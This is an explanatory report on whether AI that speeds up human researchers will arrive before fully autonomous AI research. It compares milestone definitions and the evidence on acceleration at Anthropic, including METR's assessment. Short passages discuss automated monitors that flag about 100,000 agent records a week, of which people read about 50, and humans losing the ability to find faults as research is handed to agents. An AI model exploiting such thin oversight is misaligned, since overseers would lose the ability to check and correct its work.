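# Forecasting whether AI research uplift or full AI research autonomy arrives first

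## What uplift and autonomy mean, and why their order matters

AI companies use their AI systems to help build the next ones. These systems can speed up research by making human researchers faster, which is called uplift, or by doing the research without humans, which is called autonomy. The two may arrive years apart or almost together, and governments and companies would have to prepare differently for each case. Forecasting which will arrive first starts with the work AI researchers do.

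### How AI research is done

Research on large AI models runs in a loop. Someone has an idea, perhaps a change to the way a model learns that might let it get more out of the same training. Someone writes the code to try the idea on a small model. The code runs on costly specialised chips, and someone reads the results and decides whether to drop the idea, adjust it or try it at a larger scale. A few ideas survive into the main training run, which can take three months or more according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

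*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work between two overlapping jobs. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble data. Much of the scientists' work is hard to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. Research taste is the skill of choosing which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

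AI entered the research loop mainly through engineering work. AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, now write most of the code at the leading developers. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Agents also run experiments and, in some projects, propose their own. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Technical primer* (2026).

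### Uplift, autonomy and the phase between them

Uplift is the speed-up of AI research that comes from human researchers using AI. A programmer working with an AI assistant gets uplift, and so does a researcher who gives an agent a whole experiment to run overnight, because the researcher still chooses each experiment. AI can therefore do much of the work unaided while the research as a whole still depends on people.

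Autonomy means that AI does all of AI research, without needing human work to keep up the pace. A company has reached autonomy if it could send all its researchers home and its models would keep improving as fast as before. However much the agents do by themselves, the company has not reached autonomy if their work would stall or drift after a few weeks without the researchers. A company that has reached autonomy might still keep people on to approve its largest decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treats the handoff to AI as complete only once agents have both the ability and the authority to make such decisions.

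The centaur phase is the period when people working with AI achieve more than either people or AI alone. The name comes from chess, where for a time a player with a computer could beat any computer playing alone. Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the term for software engineering and thought the phase might be "very brief", perhaps only a few years.

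A forecaster can infer little about research speed from a high degree of autonomy on some tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open AI model, grades how independently AI handled each part of the developers' own research, and states that the grades do not measure productivity. The AI planned and ran experiments within goals people had set, but it mostly followed procedures people had specified when designing model architectures and learning algorithms. A team in that position could be working much faster than before while its AI is still far from full autonomy.

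### Faster researchers and faster progress

Forecasters measure the speed-up from AI with two numbers that readers often confuse. The labour multiplier is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities improve overall with AI's help than without it.

A bakery illustrates the difference between the labour multiplier and the progress multiplier. One baker makes bread one batch at a time, and each batch takes 50 minutes of kneading and shaping, then 40 minutes in the oven. A machine cuts the handwork to 10 minutes. The baker would have to work five times faster to match that without the machine, so the labour multiplier is 5. But a batch now takes 50 minutes instead of 90, so the baker makes bread only 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to the progress multiplier. Even if the handwork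 took no time, the progress multiplier could not exceed 2.25, because each batch would still need 40 minutes in the oven.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses effective compute to relate faster research to AI progress. Effective compute is training compute (the computing power used to train a model) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Faster researchers can improve the algorithms faster, but they don't change how fast training compute grows, because that growth comes from the company buying more chips. For effective compute to grow twice as fast through better algorithms alone, algorithmic efficiency has to grow roughly two to three times as fast.

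Better algorithms in turn take experiments as well as labour, and AI assistance does not supply the chips to run those experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, and so squares the two-to-three figure to get a labour multiplier of about 4 to 9 for a doubling of progress. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and calls the result very uncertain. Cotra pictures a labour multiplier of 10 as a single researcher living through ten days for every calendar day, which is a bigger gain than having ten researchers, because ten researchers get in each other's way.

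A company's staff may report working ten times faster while its models improve only twice as fast on an index of progress. Using the staff's figure as the pace of progress would then overstate that pace about fivefold.

### Three possible orders

Large uplift may come years before autonomy. Toner and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In the Amdahl's law model, named after the rule in computing that a process is limited by the parts nobody can speed up, AI takes over coding and experiments but cannot devise whole new research programmes. People have to do that at their own speed, so progress stays manageable. In the "expanding pie" model, each round of automation creates new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. Progress may then be very rapid with people still at the centre, so a long centaur phase does not necessarily mean slow progress.

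*Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper on AI agents that run research projects, argues that even a successful experiment does not reveal what to investigate next, and that agents with the same assumptions tend to have the same blind spots. Adding agents can therefore increase the number of attempts without broadening what they investigate.

Autonomy may instead follow large uplift closely. Faster research produces better AI, which takes over more of the research and makes it faster again. In the "explosion" version of Toner and colleagues' productivity-multiplier model, AI adds perhaps 20% to researchers' productivity at first, then multiplies it by 10, by 100 and by 1,000, while human involvement falls towards zero. Competition also pushes companies towards autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that Claude sessions are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for human input. Once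 people are the slowest part of the process, each human step a company removes speeds up its research more than the last, and its rivals have the same incentive to remove them.

The remaining possibility is that autonomy arrives before any large rise in the pace of progress. AI might replace researchers at roughly their own speed and quality, while limited chips, long training runs or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas keep progress from speeding up much. In a similar scenario that Toner and colleagues call "fizzle", automation keeps spreading, but the research yields too little to drive further gains, and capabilities level off early.

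This last order needs strong assumptions. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research, at running costs like today's, a single developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ. For the pace to stay about the same, nearly all the extra labour would have to be worthless, or the agents would have to be far more expensive to run. The pace also seems to have risen already, with people still in charge. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the model-evaluation nonprofit METR, put the company's progress at about twice its earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the central figure is right and most of the rise is due to AI, a forecaster who counts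 a doubling as large can rule this order out for Anthropic, but one who requires a tenfold rise cannot.

### What hangs on the order

The order of uplift and autonomy, and the time between them, most directly affect how much warning governments get. If large uplift came years before autonomy, governments could watch progress speed up, see what the faster research produced and change the rules while AI research still needed people. If it came only months before, they might get little further warning after the first clear rise in pace. AISI warns that such speed-ups could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. If autonomy came first, the pace of progress would give no warning. Outsiders would have to know whether people or AI systems were doing the research inside companies, and Toner and colleagues describe what companies disclose about this as patchy and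 voluntary.

The order also affects whether people understand the research as it speeds up. A person who has to choose the next experiment has to understand something of the last one, so a long centaur phase keeps a number of people close to the work, though they may still check little of it. Pistillo and colleagues report that automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and that people read about 50 of them. Chan and colleagues expect people to lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find faults as their part in the research shrinks, although they acknowledge that AI could speed up safety research too. A long gap between uplift and autonomy therefore gives people time to build better ways of checking the work, but does not ensure that they will use that time.

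Safety rules raise a more practical problem, because companies and lawmakers tie precautions to milestones. A rule that takes effect only when AI research is fully autonomous would not cover years of very fast progress under human direction. But if the trigger were faster progress, the rule would miss a company whose agents had replaced its researchers without speeding up research, even though perhaps nobody there could still follow the work.

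Something like the first gap has already occurred. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, automating research. METR (2026), in an outside review, accepted the conclusion but objected that the argument overlooked a substantial acceleration of AI research before full automation. A better milestone does not guarantee early notice either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

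### The question in late 2026

At the leading developers, people now direct research that agents increasingly carry out. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. Decision-making has shifted to agents the least, as people still set the broad directions and make the consequential choices, such as whether to release a model. Two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) gave preliminary evidence that agents could not yet do open-ended research on their own, though the paper adds that AI might accelerate the field without that ability.

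Substantial uplift has therefore come first, at least at Anthropic, and most of the remaining dispute is about how long the gap before autonomy will last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues for a short gap and quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data by the writer Benjamin Todd. In that extrapolation, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. This depends on the last tasks being about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. People who expect a long gap doubt that they will be, arguing that AI has so far taken over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

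More data may not settle the disagreement. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, those who expected fast progress could attribute an AI failure to poor software tools that would soon improve, and those who expected slow progress could attribute an AI success to an unusually tidy task. Neither side had to change its forecast. Forecasters can avoid this problem by writing down, before the evidence comes in, what would count as large uplift and what would count as autonomy.

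## Choosing milestones that can be checked

To estimate the time between uplift and autonomy, a forecaster has to choose one event to represent each. The wording of these definitions matters more as the events get closer. Cotra (2026) writes in *Six milestones for AI automation* that, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. A usable milestone specifies what to measure, what to compare it with, how large the change has to be and who decides whether it has happened. None of the leading definitions specifies all four.

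### Milestones for uplift

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The July 2026 version contains an uplift milestone called "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the earlier rate. The new rate has to be double what the company would expect without major help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.
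- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity, so that the trend seems likely to bring still faster progress.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the pace means. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years would multiply it by 81, so a company moving at double the pace would achieve an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

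The July version also excludes AI help that only offsets a slowdown. If good ideas became so hard to find that progress would have fallen to half its old pace, and AI restored that pace, the progress multiplier would be 2. Anthropic would not count this as dramatic acceleration, because progress would not visibly speed up and the trend might simply continue. The company wants to catch the start of rapid self-improvement, which it admits has been difficult to define. A forecaster who uses this milestone will be predicting when progress visibly speeds up, and may miss uplift that only makes up for a slowdown.

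Anthropic still leaves much to judgement. It does not name the measure of overall capabilities, it requires only that AI's role be plausible, and it decides for itself whether the doubling has happened. Readers can therefore disagree about the date. In November 2026, Cotra thought Anthropic had already reached the threshold, while the company wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently" do so.

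A stricter milestone comes from a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, a threefold acceleration. METR measures the growth in effective compute between an older model and a newer one by how much more compute developers would have needed to match the newer model with the algorithms of the older model's time, if they had about three months to adapt to the larger amount.

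The fixed comparison period prevents later arguments about which years count as normal. Deciding when two models perform equally well is harder. METR's definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to compare the models' economic value. The definition also doesn't require AI to cause the speedup, so a surge of spending on chips could satisfy it. If the pace only just triples, it has to stay there for two years before anyone can confirm the milestone.

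### Milestones for autonomy

Cotra tests for autonomy by imagining that the leading AI company dismisses all its technical staff. AI research counts as fully automated if the company's progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the figure arbitrary, and a forecaster can choose a smaller one. Autonomy in the full sense, with no slowdown, would come somewhat later.

Cotra also names three points along the way. At adequacy, AI could make some progress without people, however slowly. At parity, removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people would. At supremacy, research would go faster without people, because working with them would slow it more than their contributions would speed it up. Cotra places the 25% test a little beyond parity.

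One possible milestone for autonomy is parity, the point at which AI alone would make faster progress than people alone. Parity becomes easier to reach as uplift grows. If the progress multiplier is 2, people alone would move at half the joint pace, so AI alone has to exceed half that pace. If the multiplier is 10, AI alone has to manage only a little more than a tenth of the joint pace, and dismissing the staff could still slow the company's progress by almost 90%. A company could therefore reach parity while still depending heavily on its researchers.

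The main weakness of Cotra's test is that no company is likely to carry it out. Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy without anyone being able to tell, since nobody would hand research over to AI that could barely do it. The test also sets no minimum duration, although a company might keep going for some weeks on plans its former staff had left behind, and no limit on the replacement's cost. Anthropic's policy does limit cost. Its threshold for automated research is crossed either by dramatic acceleration or if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Deciding whether the models could replace them also means judging something that has not been tried.

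The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by the skill, speed and number of AI workers. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI agent that can finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best coder. The company must also be able to run 30 such agents for each of its human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. A superhuman AI researcher would meet the same standard for a top researcher's whole job. The group's later model uses a simpler coding milestone, the Automated Coder, which could replace a company's entire coding staff.

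The coding milestones come too early to count as autonomy, since Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that, in the most likely case, elite human scientists would direct large teams of superhuman coders. The superhuman AI researcher milestone may come too late, because it requires 30 times the speed of human researchers. AI that did all of a company's research at the speed and quality of its present staff would be autonomous but would fall far short of this milestone. A forecaster who defines autonomy this way therefore almost rules out in advance that it could arrive before a large rise in the pace of progress.

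OpenAI has set itself two goals with more modest wording. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines one of them, an automated research intern, as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company announced in September 2026 that it had reached this goal. The definition gives no success rate and allows people to step in. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Reaching this goal is therefore a sign of uplift.

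OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment "under human supervision". This definition does not require autonomy, although the name suggests it. If supervision means approving a few large decisions, the company might keep its pace without people, but if it means choosing the problems and noticing when an agent has gone wrong, the company would still be in the centaur phase. A forecaster using the 2028 goal as a milestone therefore has to specify what would happen to the pace of research if the supervisors left.

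### Multipliers that measure different things

Comparing a labour multiplier with a progress multiplier produces an error that grows as progress speeds up. The figures below show how large the error gets if Anthropic's example of ninefold yearly growth is extended. They assume that training compute keeps tripling every year, and they keep Cotra's simplification that labour and experiment compute matter equally. They leave out the extra labour researchers need as ideas become harder to find.

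| Progress multiplier | Yearly growth in effective compute | Yearly growth from better algorithms | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labour multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 81-fold | 27-fold | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 729-fold | 243-fold | 5 | 25 |

The speed-up of algorithmic progress is a third quantity, and it is easily confused with the speed-up of staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would bring a "progress multiplier" of 5, which counts only improvements in software, with computing power held fixed. Suppose a company's staff work nine times as fast with AI as without it. On the assumptions above, its algorithms are improving only three times as fast, so it has not reached the multiplier forecast for a superhuman coder. Its staff would have to work 25 times as fast to reach it.

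### Coding is only part of research

AI can become superhuman at coding long before it can run a research programme. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster, but they estimate that algorithmic progress would be only five times faster, because the other parts of research would hardly speed up.

Tests of the two abilities already give very different results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. One technique is a small sample, but unlike most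 coding tests, the task requires an original idea.

A forecaster can therefore expect very strong coding ability and still doubt that autonomy is near. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take people years or even decades, where the results can be checked easily and with few resources and the work needs few new ideas. Yet he put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly below 30%.

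### Little autonomy does not mean little uplift

Anthropic made the opposite mistake in its February 2026 risk report. It based its low-risk conclusion on the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work needed for research in important fields, and was not very close to doing so. It used AI research as an early indicator for the other fields.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, given three months and modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher. Five people initially chose an answer other than the lowest. After Anthropic contacted them, 15 of the 16 employees had given the lowest answer, and the other had never answered directly.

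METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have given the same answer. The form described the abilities it asked about as ones "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers. METR also knew from its own randomised trials that developers are poor judges of how much AI affects their work.

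METR's objection about acceleration before full automation would apply even to a perfect survey, because the survey covered only whether AI could replace researchers. METR gave the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs every experiment and analyses the results, while people choose the overall direction. Anthropic had itself distinguished between replacing researchers and speeding up progress in its March 2025 policy, which set separate thresholds for automating entry-level research and for dramatic acceleration.

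METR accepted the low-risk conclusion for reasons outside Anthropic's argument. METR's own tests had shown the model's limits, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. For later reports, METR recommended tracking how fast algorithms become more efficient and how much Anthropic spends on research. These figures bear directly on the pace of progress, whether or not people are still involved in the research.

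Large uplift does not imply that autonomy is close. In farming, one of Cotra's examples, harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall to zero without people, because nobody would operate the tractors. Farming has therefore had enormous uplift and no autonomy.

### How the definition changes the gap

Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 forecast illustrates how much a predicted date depends on the choice of milestone, though they have since replaced the model behind it. The forecast assumed that the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and that training compute would stop growing. On those assumptions, their median dates were July 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher and November 2027 for a "superintelligent" AI researcher, vastly better than the best human.

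They expected algorithmic progress to be 5 times as fast as without AI in March, 25 times as fast in July and 250 times as fast in November. If autonomy means the superhuman AI researcher, predicted for July, a forecaster who counts a fivefold speed-up as large uplift would find that uplift comes first by four months. With a threshold of 25, the two would arrive together, and with a threshold of 250, autonomy would come first by four months. If the forecaster kept the fivefold threshold but used the superhuman coder as the milestone for autonomy, both would arrive in March. The predicted course of AI development is the same in all these cases.

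The choice of autonomy milestone can matter even more. In April 2026 Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within a further year. Whatever the uplift milestone, measuring the gap to supremacy instead of adequacy would make it up to three years longer. Two people who share all of Cotra's expectations could therefore disagree about whether the centaur phase will be short or long because they chose different autonomy milestones.

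### Writing down a pair

Anthropic's doubling and Cotra's 25% test pair well because both concern the pace of a company's progress. A forecaster should apply them to the same company, since Cotra's test refers to whichever company is in the lead at the time. Otherwise, if the lead changed hands, the forecaster might measure the gap between uplift at one company and autonomy at another. Both milestones should also use the same capabilities index and the same minimum period. A year would be long enough to prevent a single unusually good model from meeting a milestone, and for the company to use up any plans left by departing researchers.

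Both milestones also need a judge, such as an outside assessor with access to the company's internal records. The assessor could estimate how much of a rise in pace is due to AI, and how much pace the company would lose without its staff. METR has attempted the first estimate at Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For the second estimate, the assessor could compare research projects the company ran with and without human direction. The forecaster should also say in advance what happens if the assessor is unsure, for instance that a milestone counts as met once the assessor thinks it more likely than not that it has been.

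If the doubling at Anthropic has already happened, forecasters can measure when it occurred and need to predict only when autonomy will arrive. A threefold acceleration would then be a useful second uplift milestone, because autonomy could still arrive before it.

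## Estimating how much AI already speeds up research

After defining both milestones, a forecaster needs to estimate how close AI research already is to the uplift milestone. This requires comparing researchers' progress with what they would have done without AI, which nobody can observe at a company where everyone uses it. Each kind of evidence therefore relies on a substitute for that missing baseline, and the quality of the substitute limits the quality of the estimate. Code counts use the company's own earlier years, surveys use what staff imagine they would have done without AI, trials use tasks that people did without AI, and capability trends use the continuation of an old trend line.

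### Lines of code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. The timing suggests that AI caused the rise.

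Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality. The quality probably hasn't fallen sharply, since many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026.

A bigger difficulty is that when AI makes code easy to produce, people take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But without Claude nobody would have done it, so the company's gain was the value of the fixes, which could be far less than the value of four years of an engineer's time.

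In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

A simplified calculation shows how an eightfold increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in research output. It assumes that a researcher divides the day between coding and other work in fixed shares, and that output is proportional to code^s × other work^(1−s), where s is the share of time spent coding. If coding takes a third of the day, eight times as much code raises output by a factor of 8^(1/3), which is 2. If it takes half the day, output rises 2.8 times, and if it takes a tenth, only 1.2 times. A forecaster can therefore infer little about uplift from the number of lines written without knowing how researchers spend their time. The calculation also assumes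 that the extra code is as useful as the old.

### Staff surveys

A survey can cover all of a researcher's work. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. That condition excludes the extra tasks that inflate the code count. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower but found the estimate plausible.

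By October the self-reported figure had reached about 12. It came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The two polls used different methods and asked about different models, so they do not show that uplift tripled in seven months.

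Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a literal fourfold speed-up would mean. Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all its AI but its technical staff could do four hours' work in every hour without getting tired. They would have to think, write and hold meetings four times as fast, as well as code. Redwood Research considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful.

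An employee could still honestly answer "four". Someone who had just watched an agent finish a day's coding in an hour might well think of that task first and forget the meetings and the waiting for results. The October figure of 12 is close to the labour multiplier of about 10 that Cotra inferred from the pace of Anthropic's progress. The agreement adds little confidence in either number, because the first comes from an emoji poll and Cotra calls the second very uncertain.

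### Controlled trials

From February to June 2025, METR ran a controlled trial with experienced open-source developers. It randomly assigned which tasks they did with AI, so the result does not depend on their impressions of their own speed. The developers took longer with AI than without it. This result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 software projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) published these results in February:

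| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both results from the second trial are also compatible with no effect.

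The true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any single task had taken.

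METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more. The trial is even weaker evidence of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic in late 2026, because researchers there use newer models for different work.

Random assignment is the best of these methods in principle, but it works less well as AI becomes more useful and fewer people agree to do without it. METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer hold back particular tasks, but volunteers would be even harder to find. METR has also considered giving everyone the same fixed tasks. This solves the selection problem, but the tasks may not resemble the work developers would choose.

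### The pace of capability gains

If AI speeds up research, new models should improve on old ones faster than before. Anthropic points to the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, so it is growing about 1.75 times as fast.

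Anthropic illustrates this trend with three models. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take 12 hours. The time horizon therefore grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Taken alone, these points would suggest a slowdown, so the apparent trend depends heavily on which models are chosen.

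Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. METR put Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, near the upper limit of its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes the same difficulty in measuring public models' skills at AI research.

A new technique can speed up AI progress for a time even if nobody is working any faster, so faster progress does not have to come from uplift. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted several curves to past data on four measures of capability and checked which curves best predicted data that had been held back. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

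Another approach is to count discoveries. In an August 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. This measures finished results, so people cannot raise the count just by writing more code. But AI can find security flaws or prove theorems without helping anyone build a better model, and AI companies keep many of their own discoveries secret. An earlier entry, from April, separated human from agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. Outsiders can see who made each improvement, but the contest is much smaller in scale than research inside a company.

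### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment used internal records to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models, though METR did not ask to test those models itself.

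METR depends on donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

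METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The judgement covers well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a gradable result. Most of the team agreed, but METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

The public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast AECI rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

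The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. It also doesn't allow for uncertainty in the scale of the index, since the number of points a model gains by solving harder tasks depends on how much harder the analyst assumes those tasks are. When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

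The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case 1.4 could be the misleading figure.

METR then guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the faster pace by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first rose. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more of them.

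AI was still providing uplift. METR found that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

Readers can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to protect information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

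The redactions make the 80% figure harder to check than the 1.9. Outsiders can draw their own trend lines through METR's published chart of AECI scores, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting most of the rise to AI. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR describes much of it as open to several plausible interpretations. METR considered all of it, and its overall judgement was still close to the benchmark figure, so the redacted evidence probably did not point to a very different pace.

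### Had Anthropic already doubled its pace?

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace of that research. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But according to Brinsa, it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

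In its formal review of the report, METR said only that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, while Cotra concluded in November that Anthropic had already reached it. The figures cannot settle this, because a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and Anthropic's own estimates were rising during the autumn. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment came out.

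METR compared the new pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy compares it with the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. If part of the earlier period was faster than the rest, the policy's ratio would be lower than METR's. A forecaster who uses the doubling as a milestone should therefore treat it as nearly or just reached, without giving it an exact date.

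### Other explanations for the faster pace

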